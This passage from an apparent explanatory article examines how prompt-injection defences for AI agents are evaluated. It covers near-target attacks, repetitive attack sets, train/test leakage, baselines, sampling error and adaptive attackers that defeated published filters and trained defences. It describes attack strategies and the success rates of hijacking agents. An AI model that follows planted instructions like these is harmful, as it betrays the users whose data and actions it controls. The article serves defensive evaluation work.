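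The hard subset also contains none of the 11 attacks (out of 56) that steal data, so the table gives no prevention rate for data theft. For four of the five models, the prompt-level defences covered only seven of the ten tasks, so small differences between rows shouldn't count for much.

#### The same attack in different software

Most of these results come from one piece of agent software, Mini-SWE-Agent. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded there and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Part of the drop may be chance, because an attack that works once may fail on the next try even in the same software. But a drop this large suggests that the software around a model strongly affects its ASR.

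### Goals that resemble the user's task

Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time in Nguyen and colleagues' suite, and the model completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. It often treated planted instructions as steps the task required and carried them out with the rest of the work. *On Task, Off Track* studies a related weakness, in which an agent resists attacks that clearly abandon the user's task but accepts those that seem to belong to it.

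The main example in *On Task, Off Track* is a user who asks an agent to write a public announcement for a workshop from planning notes. The notes give a start time of 10 a.m., and the user asks the agent to leave out private contact details. An attacker could try to make the agent print an unrelated word instead of the announcement, which is the kind of goal many tests use. Or the attacker could aim for an otherwise normal announcement that gives the time as 11 a.m. or includes the organiser's private phone number. The paper calls this second kind "near-target" injection. It formally defines a near-target goal as any incorrect or harmful outcome within a chosen distance of a given correct outcome, where distance measures how much the two outcomes differ.

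The benchmark's developers give a language model the user's request, the relevant content and a correct outcome. The model then proposes near-target goals and writes instructions meant to achieve them. Other models and human reviewers check that each goal is wrong or harmful, because a changed answer may also be correct. The benchmark runs the same prepared attacks against every system, three times per case, and counts an attack as successful if at least one run succeeds. It does not count errors that the system also made without an attack.

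The developers tested seven models on ten sets of language tasks, such as summarising and answering questions, and on agent tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Near-target attacks had a higher overall attack success rate than attacks with a fixed, unrelated goal for every model in both settings. On the language tasks, the difference was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points when the goal was an error and 1.7 to 17.3 percentage points when the goal was harmful.

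One of the seven models was Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection. On the language tasks, its ASR was 3.2% with fixed goals, 18.4% with harmful near-target goals and 36.7% with incorrect ones. The models also ranked differently on harmful and incorrect goals, so a buyer would need to know which kind matters more in their own work.

An attacker who can add text to the planning notes could achieve an incorrect goal without planting an instruction, for example by adding a false correction of the start time. A defence against planted instructions isn't designed to remove false information, and an agent that believed the correction would make the same error. The harmful goals test obedience to planted instructions more cleanly, because nothing in the notes could make it right to publish a phone number that the user asked to leave out. The attack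 generator also had access to the user's request and a correct answer to it. Few outsiders know that much, though someone who sends a company an invoice can guess that the agent's task will be to pay it.

A wrong meeting time usually does less damage than stolen data, so developers should publish a separate rate for near-target cases, not just a new average that includes them. Separate rates would also show whether a defence recognises unauthorised instructions in general or only those that look out of place.

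### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

A test can contain many attacks but little variety. Developers often train a second model to write attacks by rewarding it each time one succeeds against the agent. Once that model finds a trick that works, it can keep collecting rewards by repeating the trick with a different account number or greeting. If 900 of the 1,000 attacks in a suite are versions of one trick, a defence that blocks only that trick will have a prevention rate of 90%.

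He and colleagues studied how such repetition affects an agent when developers train it on the attacks. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from AgentDyn. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks to see which copy became harder to hijack.

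The test uses 40 pairs from AgentDojo and three kinds of attack that were not used to train either copy. One attack is a fixed template, and the other two revise their text over about 250 attempts per pair. The reported result is the highest of the three success rates. The comparison was repeated with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate correct actions instead of earning rewards for good results.

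| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |

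PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first comparison shows a large gap. The others differ by one or two tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. The 40 pairs were deliberately chosen to be hard, as simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the percentages are not estimates for AgentDojo as a whole. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more attacks make a better defence, but only weak evidence that they make a worse one.

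#### Counting techniques instead of texts

He and colleagues suspected that the tools were reusing a few techniques. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could score well on such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To measure variety of technique instead, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They converted the descriptions into vectors and looked for a small set of basic techniques, 32 in their main experiments, that could be combined to reproduce all the descriptions. A second model then scored how fully these techniques explained each new attack, from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means the attack probably uses known techniques with different wording.

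By this measure, new attacks from RL-Hammer and PISmith soon added little coverage. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2 when He and colleagues used it to explain a separate set of attacks. They then built an attack tool that receives an extra reward of 1 minus the score for each successful attack, and its collection reached about 0.6.

The new tool also collected more attacks than PISmith, with 8,299. Training on them reduced the highest ASR on Qwen3-4B to 20.0% with reinforcement learning and 2.5% with supervised fine-tuning, the best results for that model. This suggests that the problem with PISmith's collection was repetition, not size. But the collections also differed in other ways, and He and colleagues do not claim that narrow coverage was the only cause. They also have not compared the judging model's scores with human labels.

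*AutoPI* cites another experiment with a similar result. Researchers added automatically generated attacks to a model's training, but most of these followed two templates. The ASR on a kind of attack the model had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Test suites can also contain many attacks that use the same technique. Developers can reduce this problem by grouping attacks by technique and publishing a prevention rate for each group. Software that compares only the words will group attacks badly, since two texts may use the same technique but share hardly any words. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers to ask vendors how many distinct techniques they tested, because the number of successful attacks mostly reflects how much testing they did.

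### When the test resembles the training data

Repetition does more harm when the same tricks appear in both a defence's training data and its test. Suppose a developer trains a filter on 8,000 attacks from a collection of 10,000 and tests it on the other 2,000. No text appears twice, but the two parts have the same authors, formatting and techniques, so the filter may do well by learning what the collection looks like.

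Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for signs of this in defences trained on labelled examples of attacks. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted how often the model refused each. Without this training, Llama 3 refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After training with StruQ, a method that teaches a model to separate instructions from data, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. Attacks often come late in the training examples, and the model seems to have learned to refuse whatever comes last. On a benchmark that always puts the attack at the end, these refusals would look like resistance to attacks.

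Filters can react to single words in a similar way. Li and colleagues tested 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. The filter ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 53.9% of them, but 23.8% after the words were removed. Lakera Guard's rate fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so the words account for a small part of its errors.

These experiments used harmless text, so they show what the defences learned but not how much that inflates a prevention rate. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the inflation directly for detectors. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 harmless and malicious texts. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as the model processed each text.

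Fomin first tested the detectors in the usual way, with training and test texts from the same datasets. He then trained them on all the datasets but one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. His main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector based on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 on datasets left out of training, so the share of pairs it ranked the wrong way round rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

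Part of the reason is that 11 of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless texts. A detector can classify all of one company's old emails correctly from their layout, without identifying anything that distinguishes an attack. But the gap remained when Fomin looked only at datasets with both kinds of text. It also varied widely, with accuracy falling by 1.2 points on one dataset and 25.4 on another, so leaving out a single convenient dataset would not be enough. His collection includes jailbreaks and other harmful requests, and no agent took any action, so the size of the gap may be different on agent benchmarks.

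A developer can also hold out whole families of attack by training the defence without any example of one technique, testing it on that technique, and repeating the process for the others. Holding out sources matters too. Fomin points out that TaskTracker, an earlier detector, was trained without certain types of attack, but its training and test data came from the same datasets. The new techniques in its test could therefore have appeared in a familiar format.

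Developers should also remove duplicates between datasets before they hold anything out, since public collections may contain copies of the same texts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation called Gate AI that does both. The paper also points out that the standard datasets cover different threats, with one containing direct injections, another indirect ones, and a third jailbreaks. If a developer trains on the first and tests on the second, a poor result could come from the change of source or from the change of threat. With several sources for each threat, the developer could separate the two. Some of those sources should be hidden test sets, so that outsiders can't train on them.

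He and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to find a separate test. They trained on AgentDyn and tested on AgentDojo, which had no user tasks or attacker goals in common. But AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, so the two share tools for email, calendars, banking and files, and some of their attacker goals are similar, such as sending money to the attacker's account. This split is still much stricter than dividing one collection at random. A developer who describes a test as "unseen" should specify whether the wording, the technique, the attacker's goal, the user's task or the source was new to the defence.

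## Baselines, repeated attempts and sampling error

Even a test with varied attacks and a sound checker can give several different percentages for the same defence. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 attacks on an agent and 400 succeed. The developer then adds a defence that includes a filter and runs the same attacks again. This time 20 succeed, and the filter flags 700. Three headlines would all be true:

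- The defence "stops 98% of attacks", because 980 of the 1,000 failed.
- The defence "cuts successful attacks by 95%", because successes fell from 400 to 20.
- The defence "detects 70% of attacks", because the filter flagged 700.

The 98% is the share of attacks that failed with the defence in place, including 600 attacks that had also failed without it. The defence cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 40% to 2%, an absolute reduction of 38 percentage points. Dividing that by the undefended ASR of 40% gives the relative reduction, 95%. The 70% is the share of attacks flagged, and it measures only the filter. If the defence blocked everything the filter flagged, and the 20 attacks that succeeded were among the 400 that had succeeded without the defence, then the filter stopped 380 attacks that would have succeeded and 320 that would have failed anyway. The model resisted 280 of the 300 attacks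 the filter missed.

On a more resistant agent, 30 of the attacks might succeed without the defence and 20 with it. The developer could still say that the defence "stops 98%", but the relative reduction would be 33% and the absolute reduction would be one percentage point. Readers can tell these two cases apart only if the developer publishes the ASR with and without the defence.

### What to compare the defended agent with

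The main baseline is the same agent without the defence. The model version, system prompt, tools, user tasks and attacks must all match, and so must settings that look minor. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a mistake in one such setting in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the technical report released with the model. Gray Swan, a security company that runs some of the tests, had found that runs labelled "without thinking" had let the newest models reason before acting. In a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, the figure for Claude Opus 5 without thinking was 0.39% in July and 3.57% after the September correction.

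Old and new versions of a defence should be compared with the same undefended baseline. In a post on browser agents, Anthropic reported attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 of 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A company could have advertised the old safeguards as blocking 92.4% of attacks, although the model blocked 92.0% without them. Each figure came from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so chance could easily explain the 0.4-point gap, but not the improved safeguards' relative reduction of more than 80%.

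If a defence has several layers, developers should also test it with each layer removed in turn, which researchers call an ablation. Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest protection for browser agents, has two layers: probes that inspect what the tools return and flag apparent injections, and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic compares an agent in auto mode with one that has no safeguards. It gives no figure for an agent with probes alone, which is the setup users of its Cowork product have when auto mode is off.

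The missing test is also needed to check the claim that an attack must defeat both layers independently. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when the misses are unrelated, but 10% do when both layers miss the same attacks. Only separate results for each layer can show which case is closer to the truth.

A complicated defence should also outperform a trivial one, such as a plea in the system prompt ("prompt begging"). In Nguyen and colleagues' command-line tests, prompt begging reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by about 30 points more than either filter did. The Sanitizer that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested is another simple baseline.

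The last comparison is with an agent that refuses everything. A more informative version stops as soon as a tool returns outside text. It would still complete any user task that needs no such text, so its clean utility measures how much of the benchmark an agent can pass without facing the risk. A defence with a clean utility close to that level has protected very little useful work.

### When most attacks already fail

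If only 1% of attacks succeed against an undefended agent, any defence that doesn't raise the attack success rate (ASR) will have a prevention rate of at least 99%. This is a floor effect, because the ASR starts so close to zero that it can barely fall. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an undefended ASR near zero in the automated test AutoDojo.

The effect appears in Anthropic's July results for coding agents. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Each scenario is one situation with its own task and attacker goal. All three models in the table used thinking, and the last three columns are calculated from the published rates.

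| Model | ASR without probes | ASR with probes | Prevention rate with probes | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 97.91% | 4.94 points | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 99.82% | 0.38 points | 68% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 99.59% | 0.04 points | 9% |

The results for Opus 4.8 are much better evidence that the probes work than those for Mythos 5, even though the prevention rate with probes was higher on Mythos 5. Without the probes, enough attacks succeeded on Opus 4.8 to show whether the probes could stop them. On Mythos 5 the probes made almost no difference, with about 36 successful attacks without them and 33 with them. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11.

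Developers can avoid the floor by also testing the defence on a less resistant model, or by using only attacks that are known to work. Selecting attacks this way can inflate the baseline. Suppose every attack in a collection succeeds half the time, and a developer keeps those that succeeded on their first run. The undefended ASR of the chosen attacks would be 100% on that run but about 50% on a second, so a defence that does nothing would appear to halve the ASR. The developer has to run the chosen attacks again on the undefended agent and use the second result as the baseline.

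### What a test with no successes can rule out

No successful attacks in a test doesn't mean that the true ASR is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. If the true rate were above the limit, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one success. A test with no successes in 100 trials is therefore compatible with a true ASR of up to about 3%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 trials without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

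Results also need a range when some attacks succeed. In the invented test, 20 successful attacks out of 1,000 give a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.1% by the Wilson method, a standard calculation for small proportions. The headline "stops 98%" would be more accurate as "stops 97% to 99%".

These limits allow only for chance, not for techniques that the test left out.

### Many attempts in few scenarios

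The formulas also apply only if each trial adds new information. Two hundred attempts to make an agent leak the same file from the same folder are not 200 separate pieces of evidence about agents in general. If something about that folder makes the attack easy, many of the attempts may succeed for that same reason.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. With n attempts in total, m attempts per scenario, and a correlation ρ between attempts in the same scenario, it is:

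effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the coding test, n is 8,000 and m is 200. The 8,000 attempts would be equivalent to about 383 independent ones if ρ were only 0.1, and to 40 if every attempt in a scenario had the same result.

Anthropic's July test of computer use is an extreme case. Shade made 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 with thinking, 200 in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. The attack success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the 0.54% average does not match the rate in any scenario.

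To get a fair interval, an evaluator can resample by scenario, a form of what statisticians call the bootstrap:

1. Draw 14 scenarios at random from the original 14, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all 200 attempts for each scenario drawn, and calculate the ASR of the new set.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

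For Opus 5, about 35% of the resampled sets would leave out the one vulnerable scenario and give an ASR of zero. The 95% interval runs from zero to about 1.6%. Treating the 2,800 attempts as independent would give a much too narrow interval of 0.3% to 0.9%. To compare an agent with and without a defence, the evaluator should keep both results for each scenario drawn and calculate the difference each time.

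Even the wider interval is optimistic, because resampling can't produce a kind of scenario the test never included. Resampling also doesn't help when no attack succeeded, since every resampled set would give a success rate of zero. In that case, the evaluator can use 3/n as an upper bound on the success rate, where n is the number of scenarios. Scenarios that are versions of one template should count as one.

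Percentages can obscure how few scenarios a test has. VentureBeat reported that in a computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Those figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the whole improvement may be three scenarios. In the July test, which also had 14 scenarios, the number in which attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 with thinking rose from seven without probes to eight with them.

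#### None in 129

The browser test in the same system card is larger, with 129 scenarios and ten attempts in each. These are the results for models that used thinking:

| Model | ASR per attempt, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
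| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

With no successes in 129 scenarios, the 95% upper limit is 3/129, or about 2.3%. This is a limit on the share of such scenarios in which an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once. Without safeguards, the successes against Opus 5 were concentrated in 11 scenarios, so the attempts were not independent and the limit can't be lowered to 0.23% by dividing by all 1,290 of them. The zeros for the other models don't lower the limit either, because they come from the same 129 scenarios.

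The test still gives strong evidence that auto mode works. Attackers broke 11 scenarios on unprotected Opus 5 that they failed to break when auto mode was on, and there were no scenarios that they broke only with auto mode on. If auto mode made no difference, the chance of all 11 differences favouring it would be about the same as the chance of 11 coin tosses all landing heads, or 1 in 2,048.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* credited the model, citing zero broken scenarios out of 129. But Mythos 5 also had zero with auto mode, and its attack success rate was nearly 30% without it. Opus 4.8, which was even easier to attack without safeguards, had one broken scenario with auto mode, which puts the upper limit on its true attack success rate at about 3.6%. Opus 5 is a large improvement on Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but any improvement with auto mode is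 too small to measure.

### The chance of at least one success

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack success rate (ASR) of 2% gives an attacker a 26% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. A per-attempt prevention rate of 98% is therefore weak protection against someone who can send an email every day for three months.

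Anthropic reports results for one, ten and 15 attempts on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. The July version has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Gray Swan took the attacks from a public competition and chose those that worked on many models. Without additional safeguards, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at 15.

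The formula predicts 3.0% at 15 attempts. Rounding can't explain the whole gap, because even a true rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. Other models show the same pattern. The last two rows come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | ASR at one attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Reported |
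|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, while the formula applies one average rate to all of them. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average ASR is 2%, so the formula predicts 26% for 15 attempts. The actual average after 15 attempts is 9.6%, and it can't exceed 10% however many attempts the attacker makes. Whenever scenarios differ in how easy they are to attack, and attempts within each one are independent, the formula overestimates the ASR for repeated attempts.

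If the benchmark weights its 28 scenarios equally, an average of 2.0% could come from a single scenario in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 56% of the time, with no risk in the other 27. A user whose work resembled that scenario would face a far greater risk than 2.0%. Readers would need the results for each scenario to tell whether the risk is concentrated in this way.

The formula gives too low a result when attackers learn from their failures. In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers started with a success rate of 0.49% against GPT-5.5 and reached 65.23% by revising their text. At the starting rate, 64 independent attempts would have had about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer therefore has to test repeated attempts, because the risk from a persistent attacker can't be calculated from a single-attempt rate.

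An attacker can also repeat an attack by sending the same email to many people. If it goes to 1,000 inboxes and the attack success rate is 0.2%, the expected number of hijacked agents is two, whether or not the results are independent. But the agents may all run the same model and read the same text, so their results are likely to be similar. Most such emails might hijack no agents, while an occasional one might hijack hundreds.

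### The same benchmark two months later

In the September system card, Anthropic reports results on a larger version of the benchmark, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 0.4% at one attempt, 3.6% at ten and 4.8% at 15. Its prevention rate at 15 attempts was therefore 95.2%, down from 98.0% on the smaller version.

The September test also added fallbacks, in which Anthropic's classifiers pass some requests that look like hacking or dangerous biology to another Claude model. Fallbacks didn't raise the ASR for Fable 5.1 or its predecessor on this benchmark, so the new scenarios are a more likely cause of the change. If the original 28 scenarios still averaged 2.0% and all 37 count equally, the nine new ones must have averaged about 13.5%. Adding nine scenarios was enough to more than double the reported ASR, which suggests that 28 were too few to support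 a precise figure.

Fable 5.1 did better, with an attack success rate of 0.1% at one attempt and 1.0% at 15. The 0.1% figure comes from five successes in 7,124 runs. At 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and zero in other tool use, so the overall 1.0% understates the risk for someone who wants an agent to operate their computer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it reports.

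The September browser test used 110 scenarios, down from 129. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode, so the upper limit on the attack success rate with auto mode is about 2.7%. Combining the two sets of scenarios to reduce this limit would be wrong if they overlap.

Fallbacks mattered much more in the coding test. Fable 5.1 had an ASR of 9.26% without probes, but Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The published rate is useful to a customer, who would get the same mixture of models, but it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5.1 itself resists attacks. Opus 4.8 also answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5, which probably explains much of the rise in Opus 5's ASR from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September.

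Anthropic also reports results from a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions trained on the 40 coding scenarios that the test uses, which Anthropic considers far more favourable to the attacker than real conditions. Against Opus 5 with thinking, the stronger version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts without probes and 18.21% with them. The probes therefore cut the success rate per attempt by 80%, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, with and without probes. Without probes, changing only the attacker reduced the prevention rate per attempt from 97.3% to 9.1%.

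## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Many published prevention rates come from static tests, in which testers fix the attack text before running the defence. An adaptive attacker changes the text in response to the defence or the results of earlier attempts.

### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the design

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key in minutes but can't replace a whole system each time someone captures a manual. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to much more than ciphers.

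The assumption that attackers know the defence fits AI agents well. A company that sells an email assistant gives every customer the same defence, so an attacker can study it by becoming a customer. Anyone can download several of the best-known filters, test thousands of messages on them in private, and send only the one that gets through. Most of these defences also lack anything like a cryptographic key, which can be changed if it leaks. Once attackers learn how to get past a filter, its owner has to retrain or replace it.

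### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers had already learned this with image classifiers, which are programs that label images. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for people to notice that still make a classifier give the wrong label. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate the gradient, which is used to work out how to change each pixel to make an error more likely. The attacker changes the image slightly, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this up to thousands of times.

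*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless, for example by adding a processing step that has none. Attacks that relied on the gradient failed, so the classifiers looked robust. Athalye and colleagues replaced the missing gradient with an approximation or found a way around it. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while keeping to the developers' limits on image changes. Accuracy under attack fell to zero for four of the seven.

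Developers responded by testing against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences, most of which had passed such a test, and got past them all with simpler attacks than the developers had used. Developers had often made the mistake of reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need tuning to the defence.

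One approach, adversarial training, partly held up. Developers attack the classifier during training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. One classifier trained this way kept 47% accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the method as still robust in tests, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, that its protection doesn't extend to other kinds of attack, and that it somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

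### What a test has to state about its attacker

An "adaptive" attacker can be a researcher who rewrites a message twice or a program that makes thousands of attempts. A claim that a defence withstood an adaptive attacker therefore means little unless the developer states what the attacker could see and do.

Anyone who claims a prevention rate should first state how much access the attacker had to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate gradients. At the next level, the attacker can only send queries but sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, which can show that a failed attempt came close to succeeding. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final output.

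An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their access to the model. An attacker may have the model's weights but not know that a filter is running, or may have read the filter's code without having any access to the model.

The amount of feedback attackers get also varies. In a test, the attacker may see every tool call and the filter's confidence score after each attempt, while someone who emails a real assistant to get it to send them tax documents may learn only whether the documents arrived.

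Finally, the developer should state the limit on the attacker's effort in each case, in queries, computing time or hours of human work, and whether the attacker could start again after getting stuck.

It also matters whether the defence was running while the attacker developed the attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) includes a test in which the researchers optimised attacks against an undefended Gemini 2.0 and then replayed them on the defended model. They call this test non-adaptive. Another developer might describe the same attacks as "optimised against the model", which would be true but could mislead readers.

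### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released their study in October 2025, and it was accepted for the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They tested 12 published defences, of which three change the prompt, three train the model, four are filters, and two rely on the attacker not knowing a secret. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

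Nasr and colleagues tested only eight of the 12 defences against attacks on agents in AgentDojo. Of the other four, two defend against jailbreaks and two were tested on text tasks without tools. The researchers broke these four as well, but those results are weaker evidence about agents.

#### Four ways to search for an attack

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes a text, scores the result, keeps the most promising texts, and uses them to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

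- Gradient search uses the model's internal calculations to choose better words. Nasr and colleagues used it on only one defence, because it is still unreliable for text. One well-known version makes 256,000 queries to optimise a passage of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words).
- In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an attack, sees the response and a score, and revises the attack over five rounds. It does this in 32 separate sessions for each case, and training then makes it more likely to write the kind of text that scored well. The attacking model also received the methodology section of the paper describing the defence.
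- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of attacks and has a language model rewrite the best ones. A second model scores each result from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 queries per case, but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.
- In a public contest, people wrote attacks by hand.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

#### The results on AgentDojo

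Nasr and colleagues ran the evolutionary search on 80 AgentDojo cases from the Slack, travel and workspace settings. They left out banking because they considered it less realistic for today's agents. The table compares the search with one of AgentDojo's fixed templates.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: ASR, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro: ASR, search | GPT-5 Mini: ASR, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
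| Spotlighting (marks text by source) | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (secret second run) | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer who tested only with that template could have claimed a 100% prevention rate for any product in the table.

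Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection, shows the largest change. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' own tests, the fixed template succeeded 5% of the time and the search 96%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the model Meta SecAlign was made from, the figures were 35% and 100%. The training therefore seems to stop 86% of otherwise successful attacks if the attacker uses the template, but only 4% if the attacker searches. It did slow the search, raising the median number of queries to the first success from 14 to 37.

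Attackers who knew the design of the MELON defence beat it more often in tests, but keeping the design secret would have helped only a little. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from planted text and not from the user. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time when given no information about MELON and 95% of the time when given a full description.

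Nasr and colleagues say that prompt-level defences offer no improvement over the undefended model. That is nearly true for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, a difference of about 22 cases out of 80. They expect that a larger budget would also produce a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini, but they haven't tested this. Results also vary widely between runs of the search, so the 28-point gap could shrink or grow if someone repeated the experiment.

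#### People and programs

The contest had more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants saw the user's task and the attacker's goal, wrote text to plant, and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They did not know which model they were attacking or that it might have a defence. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep trying new ideas after their first success.

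The participants and the evolutionary search had 29 scenarios in common, each combining an AgentDojo case, a model and a defence. In each of these scenarios, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

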